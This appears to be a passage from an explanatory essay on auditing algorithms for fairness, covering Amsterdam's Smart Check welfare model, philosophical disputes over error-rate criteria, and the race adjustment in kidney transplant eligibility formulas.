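A defender of matched tests can reply that the auditor changed a name, not a race, and that the system gave a different answer. This claim requires no theory of what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can change a detail of one case and observe the decision, but they object to calling the result the effect of the category itself. Tonneau and colleagues reach a similar view from their data, describing apparent race and gender effects as responses to particular signals.

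The reply works for a complaint about different treatment. If a lender refuses people with B-sounding names and approves the same files under A-sounding names, it has treated them differently, whether the software reacted to ethnicity, to social class or to the rarity of the name. But the auditor has to report the result as a finding about those names, because a lender that ignores all 40 names on the list might still penalise a dialect or a college that is common in group B.

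## Following one audit through: Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested the model for bias, corrected a disparity, tried it on live applications and then cancelled it. Outsiders can follow most of this because the city released its code and documents. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran journalists' tests on the records and returned the totals.

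Other welfare offices had done much less. Rotterdam's fraud model, built by the consulting firm Accenture, used 315 variables. Tests showed that its highest-risk profiles included non-Dutch mothers who were short of money (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025, *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*). Rotterdam admitted that it had never checked whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French agency CNAF had never audited its own model for bias (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

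Van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have spotted the problem before launch by reading the list of variables, which included language courses and neighbourhood. Amsterdam removed suspicious variables from its list, but its model still produced disparities.

### What Smart Check predicted

The model used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It did not use sex, nationality, age or postcode. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

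The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had merited investigation. An honest mistake could be enough to merit one, so the label did not mean fraud. The city acknowledged that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation. The training data also covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases had the label, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

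The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, because applicants who receive too much must repay the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

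A flag alone did not stop a payment. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. But investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and an investigation could delay money an applicant urgently needed.

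### Which error to equalise

Here, a false positive is an applicant the model flags whose application doesn't warrant investigation. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
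| Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

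The chosen measure can be equal for both groups even when the model wrongly flags a larger share of the people who need no investigation in one group. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, meeting its own standard exactly, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, against 26% of the Dutch ones.

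### The first test and the correction

The city ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw.

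The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers had the opposite tendency, more often wrongly selecting women and Dutch citizens.

To correct the nationality gap, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. For example, suppose investigators had found 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50. The remaining Western cases count as 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western cases as 1.25, so they also total 50 in each group. After reweighting, an input that reveals only an applicant's nationality group no longer helps predict the label.

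The city's weights worked in these directions, and the gap in false positive shares almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct the gap between men and women, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The impossibility theorems do not show that improving one measure always worsens another, although Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

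Reweighting also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The city did not notice because it had not included parenthood in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned of a similar problem with combinations of traits, where a model could treat migrants fairly on average but still be unfair to migrant women.

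### What happened in the pilot

The city says the live pilot ran from April to August 2023, but Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article in a Dutch law journal, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them (26%). Applicants could opt out, but none did.

| Selection process | Wrongly selected more often, by nationality | Wrongly selected more often, by sex |
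|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch citizens | Women |
| Original model, first test | Non-Dutch citizens, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference | Men still |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch citizens | Women, by 22% |

The disparities had returned in the opposite direction. There are at least four possible reasons, and more than one may have contributed.

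**Small samples.** If women and men each made half of the 1,582 applications, and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. This difference has a z-score of about 1.5, so chance could easily explain it. With the same even split of applications, the difference would be statistically significant only if more than three quarters of the flags were wrong.

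The model had learned from cases in which more than half the people were worth investigating, so it probably flagged too many ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher cut-off would have solved that problem. But the first test had also used ordinary applications, so this mismatch alone cannot explain why the gaps changed direction. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 in ways that affected their scores. If more Dutch applicants had recently moved house several times, for instance, the same scoring rule could have wrongly flagged more of them.

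Caseworkers' own biases could affect the result, because a flag counted as wrong if they decided that the application needed no investigation. Suppose the model flagged 100 of 400 Dutch applicants and 100 of 400 non-Dutch applicants, and half the flags in each group were wrong. If caseworkers mistakenly upheld 10 of the wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants, the records would contain 50 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and 40 for non-Dutch applicants. The model would appear 25% more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, although it had treated the groups equally. The pilot's disparities resembled those in the caseworkers' earlier selections, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

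The reweighting was designed to make the model less likely to flag non-Western applicants, so it could have contributed to the reversal by nationality. But it had roughly closed the gap in testing, so something else must have changed for it to overshoot in the pilot. It did not target sex, but it could have affected women indirectly, as it affected parents.

Comparing both versions of the model on the same applications would isolate the effect of reweighting. Lighthouse Reports obtained totals for both versions on the training, test and pilot data, but did not reach a conclusion about what caused the reversal. To test the caseworkers' influence, a second investigator would have to recheck a random sample of flagged and unflagged applications without seeing the score or the first decision.

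There is also reason for some caution about the records, because the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data when it reran its analysis for the journalists. The new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the main findings were the same.

### Did it select better than caseworkers?

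Accounts of the pilot's results conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, while the chance of finding an investigation-worthy application barely changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt, citing the city's letter of January 2024, also reports that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process.

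Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counted. Employees reviewed the 408 flagged applications with a six-question checklist before passing any on, so the model's flags and the cases that reached investigators were different sets. The Pulitzer Center article reports that caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports' methodology states that the model had fully replaced the old selection process. Without a parallel review, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

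The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, does not resolve the question. It marks the model as out of use but still presents the city's claims from before the pilot, including that the model selects better than staff do and treats most groups more equally.

### Objections that better error rates would not answer

In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop the project. It objected to inputs such as year of birth, and the city removed age from the model. But it also argued that processing every applicant's data this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens without enough democratic control.

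The 3% figure is a reason to doubt the system's benefits, but it does not by itself distinguish the model from the old process, in which caseworkers also reviewed every application. The objection about control is harder to answer. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned about the project only in March 2023, after years of development. She thought the council should have debated what kinds of profiling were justified, and that the money might have been better spent on staff who could meet people in person. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

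De Zwart questioned whether a city should use data about past behaviour to judge what people would do next. In November 2023 he recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown it was necessary. He also asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That system could use similar data and modelling, and its mistakes would be far less threatening to the people it selected.

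Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal. They had reason to, since the childcare benefits affair had brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

### Why the city stopped, and who disagreed

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, but could not establish with certainty from its bias analysis that the model met this requirement. Groot Wassink later told the city council that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The council accepted his decision on 17 April 2024.

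Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce it. This is a strong criticism of the standard, but Çapkurt is not neutral, because she is vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, which had approved the project.

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Under the assumptions in the sample calculation above, the city would have needed about 5,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a 22% difference between women and men. If the pilot took five months to score 1,582 applications, another year at that pace would have brought the total to roughly 5,400. But any change to the model during that year would have restarted the count. The city could also have kept testing without acting on the scores, as it had in the first test, to avoid exposing applicants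 to a model it did not trust.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers whose selections the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people should hold software to a higher standard than officials, given that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process was discriminatory but had opposed the model anyway.

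The City of Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie* lists the safeguards in the human process. A second person checks every decision on an application, staff can take training on prejudice, and the city does not ask about or record applicants' origin. None of these measures shows whether caseworkers still wrongly select women and Dutch citizens more often. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

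## Judging results when the rule rests on a disputed value

Some of Smart Check's opponents in Amsterdam would have objected to it even if its error rates had been equal across groups, because they thought the city should not profile applicants at all. Better records would not settle that disagreement. The invented lender's tables are complete, including whether refused applicants would have repaid, and people can still disagree about whether the lender is biased.

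### Where a rule takes a side

A lender that predicts repayment has decided that loans should go to the people most likely to pay them back. A public bank might prefer people whose businesses would fail without the money, and so rank the same applicants differently. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of donated organs. Doctors may want to save as many years of life as possible but also think that some patients deserve an organ more than others. Narayanan reports that the move to algorithms has favoured total benefit, with little public debate.

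The cut-off reflects how much weight is given to each kind of mistake. The lender's cut-off of 0.80 accounts for its own losses from defaults but not for the harm a refusal does to a reliable applicant. Bail decisions are harder still, because they require weighing one person's freedom against other people's safety. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Respondents might have answered differently if the question had been asked another way.

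Someone also has to decide which differences between people may affect a decision. An applicant whose parents would cover missed payments is a safer borrower. The lender could consider that support because it lowers the risk, or ignore it because considering it would reward applicants for having rich parents. Repayment data cannot show which choice is right.

The choice of groups also matters, and some disparities never appear within a single system. According to Narayanan, employers mostly use automated personality tests for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build the tests. If the tests are demeaning or do not work, low-paid workers suffer most of the harm, but comparing one employer's applicants cannot reveal this disparity. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook Narayanan wrote with Barocas and Hardt,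 treats the choice of groups as a moral question.

A verdict also depends on the baseline. Approving 50% of group B looks low compared with group A's 75%. It would look high if loan officers had approved only 40% of B before the lender adopted the software, and low again if a better model could safely approve 60%.

A practice can be wrong even if it treats every group alike. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still have been using the scores to help decide whom to jail for crimes they might commit, and many people think a state should not do that.

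### Two auditors, one table

Suppose two auditors, Ruth and Omar, receive the invented lender's full tables for the version with three risk levels and a single cut-off of 80%, and they agree on every number.

Ruth treats repayment as a fair basis for lending. Applicants with the same chance of repaying get the same decision, and the lender would lose money on average by approving anyone it now refuses. Fewer people in B get loans because fewer are safe borrowers, so Ruth finds no discrimination.

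Omar asks why only 60% of group B would repay. Suppose employers have long kept B's members out of secure jobs, leaving them with few savings. Omar considers the gap in repayment unjust and thinks refusing people loans because of it adds to the injustice. He concludes that the lender should approve both groups at the same rate.

Both auditors can calculate the effects of Omar's remedy. To approve 750 people from B, the lender would have to add the 100 applicants with a 60% chance of repaying and 150 of the 400 with a 20% chance. About 90 of these 250 people would repay, and 160 would default, leaving them with debts they could not repay. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs four, the lender's profit would fall from 750 units to 200. Omar could accept these figures, still call the gap unjust, and decide that someone other than the lender should deal with it, perhaps a government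 that guarantees the loans.

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) trace such disagreements to assumptions about things nobody can observe. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on (the "construct space") from the recorded data (the "observed space"). For example, a college may want to admit students with potential but can see only their grades and test scores.

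*On the (im)possibility of fairness* describes two worldviews and proves that each supports a different kind of rule. Under "what you see is what you get", the records closely match people's real qualities. Under "we're all equal", the groups have essentially the same qualities, so a gap between them in the records must come from the way the data arose.

| Assumption | Rule it supports | What goes wrong if the assumption is false |
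|---|---|---|
| What you see is what you get | Give people with similar records similar decisions | The rule passes on any distortion in the records |
| We're all equal | Give the groups similar decisions overall | Members of the better-qualified group get worse decisions than their qualifications merit |

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses biased arrest records as an example. If two groups reoffend at the same rate, giving one group longer sentences based on those records would be hard to justify.

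Friedler and colleagues allow two readings of "we're all equal". The first is that the groups really are the same and the data are wrong. An auditor can test that, for instance by checking whether the lender records late payments as defaults. The second is that the groups differ for reasons outside their members' control, and that decision-makers should treat them as equal anyway. Omar holds the second view, which is consistent with the tables showing that B would repay less often. No check of the records could confirm or refute his view.

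Part of the dispute is about timing. Friedler and colleagues draw on John Roemer's idea that people should answer for their efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. A college could judge applicants' current diligence, or try to estimate how diligent they would have been if they had all grown up in the same social class. Omar's view is easier to defend for a college than for a lender, because a college can help students catch up, while borrowers must repay loans from their actual income.

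### Does fairness require equal error rates?

The common statistical measures conflict when base rates differ, so philosophers have asked which of them fairness requires. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that the impossibility theorems mainly show a conflict between flawed criteria, rather than a limit on fairness. Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, using an example about coins.

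Everyone gets a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
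| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The algorithm seems perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact, and predicts as well as any method could. Yet it violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. It satisfies only calibration, since coins with a given label land heads at the rate on the label. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require the other ten criteria, because a fair algorithm can violate them.

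Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the example overlooks a difference between predicting coin tosses and predicting what people will do. A coin's chance of heads can be estimated by tossing it many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to see what happens, so it has to estimate the risk from what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that people have some right to be treated as individuals and that such estimates conflict with that right. Predictions based on other people might therefore have to meet further conditions, such as equal error rates, to be fair.

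Hedden partly answers this by imagining that the people scored by any calibrated algorithm for predicting loan defaults or crime are sent at random into two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm treats nobody unfairly because of their room. Real algorithms of this kind learn from data about other people, so the use of such data cannot by itself make unequal error rates unfair. A stronger objection is that the rooms are unlike race and gender, which Hedden acknowledges are a basis of historical oppression and influence how people behave. The example therefore shows that unequal error rates can occur without unfairness, but not that they do so in lending or policing.

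Calibration has critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) defends a more modest role for error rates. Hellman argues that calibration concerns what a court should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the court does. The article proposes comparing each group's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate, which shows the direction in which a system tends to err. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so it tended to err on the harsh side for black defendants and on the lenient side for white defendants. The invented lender's ratios are 2.2 for A and 0.4 for B, but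 here a higher ratio means more lenient errors, because a false positive is an applicant who gets a loan.

Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. They may indicate that the data are biased or that the system compounds an earlier injustice. Hedden also accepts that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, so the two disagree mainly about how strong that evidence is. In the lender's case the evidence is weak, because a single cut-off can produce the same unequal ratios. It would be much stronger if an auditor had also found that the lender marked reliable B borrowers as defaulters.

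The distinction between belief and action is less convincing, because a lender with one cut-off acts on what the score leads it to believe. If the scores are miscalibrated, the lender can hold group B to a higher standard in practice.

Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the system more accurate, even if that requires using race. Housing instability, for instance, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black ones, and a model that includes race could account for this. Hellman argues that American constitutional law allows more such uses of race than many designers assume.

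### Profit as a justification

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, which builds on earlier work with Rediet Abebe, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness accept unequal treatment if it serves the decision-maker's goal. In one of Kasy's examples, a company uses software to promote the employees likely to add most to its profits. The software predicts that Lakisha is more likely than her colleagues to have children, and that Jamal is more likely to have to care for older relatives. This might leave them less free to work outside regular hours, so the company promotes their white colleagues instead. An economist uses the same reasoning as those definitions when testifying that the system is unbiased because it maximises profit.

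This criticism applies more to lending than to medicine. If a hospital's model predicts how ill patients are, equal error rates serve the patients' interests.

Kasy would instead measure how decisions affect people's welfare, usually giving more weight to those who are worse off. For the invented lender, suppose that when a loan is repaid, the lender earns 1 and the borrower gains 5, and that a borrower who defaults loses 2. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would gain 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 on average, while the lender would lose 1. If both interests count equally, the lender should approve this applicant but not one with a 20% chance, because then both sides would lose on average.

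The lender would then approve 900 people from A and 600 from B, 250 more in total, and both groups would be better off on average. But the impact ratio would still be 0.67, and the gap in approval rates would grow from 25 points to 30. An audit that only compared the groups would not show the benefit.

Researchers cannot get the values 5 and 2 from the lender's records. They would have to find out how similar people fared with and without loans, and a fixed cut-off leaves few similar people to compare.

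Kasy also argues that the conflicts between fairness measures vanish as profit approaches its maximum, but the "maximum" in the proof is the profit of a lender that knows in advance who will repay. The proof shows that the gap in true positive rates is at most

*R*/min(*w*, 1 − *w*) × (1/*P*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*P*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *R* is the average profit lost to mistakes per applicant, and *w* is the cost of making a loan that brings in 1 if the borrower repays. *P*<sub>A</sub> is the share of all applicants who belong to A and would repay, and *P*<sub>B</sub> is the same for B. For the invented lender, *w* is 0.8, *R* is 0.065, *P*<sub>A</sub> is 0.4 and *P*<sub>B</sub> is 0.3. The limit comes to 190 percentage points, which rules nothing out because the gap cannot exceed 100. To guarantee a gap of 10 points or less, the lender would have to cut its losses from mistakes by about 95%. A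 lender that makes the best possible use of imperfect information can therefore still have very unequal error rates. Kasy's moral objection does not depend on this proof.

### Looking beyond the single decision

Narayanan argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because people's lives depend on the whole organisation around it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because of the scores themselves.

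A narrow audit can also distract from a tool that does not work. Journalists found that Retorio, which assesses job applicants on video, scored the same video much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Such a tool might be useless even if it treated every group alike. Narayanan adds that an agency might do more good by spending money to help more people than by spending it on a model that ranks them more accurately.

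Even a wider view leaves some questions of value open. In 2016, an investigation found that the share of black residents living in areas with free same-day delivery from Amazon was less than half the share of white residents. Amazon said it chose the areas based on efficiency and cost. Narayanan asks how much one company should have to do to make up for centuries of injustice, and answers that democratic politics should decide, not scholars.

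That answer has a weakness. A majority may not care about a minority's complaint, which is why discrimination law lets people take such complaints to court. Narrow audits also sometimes lead to repairs. Comparing one set of hospital risk scores with patients' illnesses led the manufacturer to work on a better prediction target.

### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower figure means worse kidney function. Some formulas also adjusted for race. According to SRTR, the registry that analyses American transplant data, this adjustment gave black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex.

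This mattered because adults in the United States generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. If the adjustment raised the estimate by 16%, a black patient whose eGFR would otherwise be 18 would have a recorded eGFR of 20.9 and could not start building up waiting time until it fell further. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed black patients' access to transplants for years. An auditor who looked only at recorded eGFRs would have found the same threshold for everyone, because the difference was in how the eGFR was calculated.

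Hedden's coin example helps explain why a formula might include race. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room A have a 10% chance of heads and those in room B have a 30% chance. Predictions can then be calibrated only if they use the room. Hedden would rather use the room than give up calibration. A defender of the race adjustment could similarly argue that, if the relationship between creatinine and kidney function differed between the groups researchers studied, leaving race out would make the estimates less accurate for at least one group.

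Measurements of patients' actual kidney function can test that argument, but they cannot show whether a doctor should apply a racial group's average to an individual patient, or which kind of error is worse. An overestimate can delay a transplant, while an underestimate can lead a doctor to withhold a drug or prescribe too small a dose.

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which recommended a formula without race. OPTN, the network that runs the American transplant system, banned race-based estimates in its rules from 27 July 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time that black patients already on the list had lost, so since January 2023 hospitals have had to search old records for black candidates whose eGFR was above 20 with the adjustment but would have been 20 or less without it. OPTN then backdates their waiting time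 to the date of that test.

More than 21,000 candidates received extra time. The median gain was 1.7 years, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, while the average wait for a transplant is three to five years. In a study described by Mass General Brigham, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of black candidates. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the change, so other events in those years may have contributed. Rates have since begun to fall again, and getting onto the list remains difficult, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*.

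Repairing the harm required more value choices. Donor kidneys are scarce, so moving some candidates up the list moves others down. After banning race from the formula, OPTN also had to use it in the remedy, because only black candidates had lost waiting time because of the adjustment.

OPTN's policy put the burden of missing records on patients, who received no extra time without them. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of the 274 eligible patients at one hospital received extra time, while 104 could not because the required test results were missing. Of the other 61, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died. OPTN could instead have given everyone without records a typical amount of extra time. Some people would then have received too much, but fewer would have received none.

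Data can still show whether a remedy works. A monitoring report by OPTN (2024) describes what the network tracks, including how many black candidates join the waiting list before starting dialysis and their eGFR when they join. A growing number of medical specialties and institutions are also moving away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

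### How much of a gap can go at no cost

Before Ruth and Omar argue about how much a smaller gap is worth, they can find out what the lender would have to give up to get one. An auditor can search for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a rule that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. In an earlier variation, rent payment records were used to identify 20 people from A and 80 from B who would repay, although the lender had placed them in the lowest level. The table compares the present rule with three alternatives that use those records.

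| Rule | Approved from A and B | Gap in points | Wrong decisions in A and B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 750 and 500 | 25 | 170 and 180 | 750 |
| Rent records only | 770 and 580 | 19 | 150 and 100 | 850 |
| Rent records, lower cut-off for B | 770 and 680 | 9 | 150 and 80 | 750 |
| Rent records, 100 fewer loans to A | 670 and 580 | 9 | 234 and 100 | 790 |

Adding the rent records narrows the gap, reduces mistakes in both groups and raises profit, if we ignore the cost of collecting them. Ruth and Omar can both support this change without settling their argument about justice. Narrowing the gap further costs the lender money.

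A rule is on the fairness–accuracy frontier if any change that improves it on one measure makes it worse on another. The present rule is not on the frontier, because using rent records improves it on every measure. Choosing between rules on the frontier requires judging how much each measure matters.

The position of the frontier depends on what the auditor measures. Giving 100 fewer loans to A produces the same gap as lowering the cut-off for B and earns the lender 40 more, so it looks better if the auditor measures only profit and the gap. But giving fewer loans to A helps nobody in B and refuses 92 people in A who would repay.

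Liu and colleagues use a definition that can avoid this because it counts each group's errors separately. One rule beats another only if it is at least as accurate for both groups, its gap is no larger, and it is strictly better on at least one of these three measures. If accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions, the lower cut-off for B beats every other rule in the table. It even beats using rent records alone, which earns 100 more, because this measure counts a refused good borrower and a default equally. If a default counts four times as much as a refused good borrower, the lower cut-off makes decisions for B less accurate, and the choice becomes a trade-off again.

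The cost of a lower cut-off for B also depends on the baseline. A claimant could say that it costs nothing, because the rule earns as much as the present one. The lender could reply that it costs 100 compared with using the rent records alone. American courts might also treat separate cut-offs as disparate treatment. A single cut-off of 60% for everyone, with the rent records, would leave a gap of 24 points and reduce profit to 600.

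Auditors have to estimate the frontier from a sample, often with outcomes missing. Liu and colleagues' 2026 draft provides confidence sets for the frontier and a test of whether accepting lower accuracy for both groups could reduce the gap further. Its most precise estimates rely on the same missing-at-random assumption as reject inference. The software and the applications to real data are still in development.

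Someone who tries a thousand rules on the same records will probably find one that looks better by luck. Liu and colleagues cite a test by Auerbach and colleagues that avoids this when outcomes are complete. It splits the data, using some cases to search for a rule and others for the final check.

Cost is another obstacle, because a claimant who has to prove that an alternative exists can rarely afford to train a large model. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose training a few small models, perhaps as few as seven, and extrapolating from them. Their formula puts an upper limit on the frontier's prediction error at each size of gap. If the contested model's error is above that limit, a better model of the same size should exist. The claimant doesn't need the model itself, but does need test data, a small sample of the training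 data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

Cen and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data. They measured performance by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions, and an employer could object that this measure doesn't reflect what its business needs. A court might also want to see an actual alternative, not just an estimate that one exists. A search that finds no alternative is even weaker evidence, because new information such as rent records can make better rules possible.

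### Making the choices open to challenge

Organisations often leave these value choices to whoever builds the model. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) recommends measurements that make explicit how benefits and harms are weighed, over technical methods that hide it. The lender could publish its target, the weight it gives each kind of mistake, the traits it refuses to use, the groups it compares and its baseline. For each choice, it could name the person responsible, give the reason and show how the results would change under the main alternative.

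People may find it hard to state their values before they see the options. Narayanan draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how much they value one aim over another by choosing between specific policies. Asking the lender's board how much equality matters to it would therefore achieve little. It would work better to have the board choose between the rows of the table and defend its choice in public. Raghavan (2024) suggests in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that standards for fair decision-making could help developers follow views that society already shares. Ruth and Omar disagree, so no standard would satisfy both of them.

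People affected by a rule can influence it more easily before the organisation has paid for the software. In Amsterdam, one member of the city council learned about Smart Check only after years of development. Narayanan gives particular weight to explanations and appeals once a system is running, which organisations tend to resist because the extra staff reduce the savings from automation. An appeal can correct a wrong entry in one applicant's file, but to challenge a cut-off that applies to everyone, people need a public consultation, a regulator or a court with the power to review the rule.
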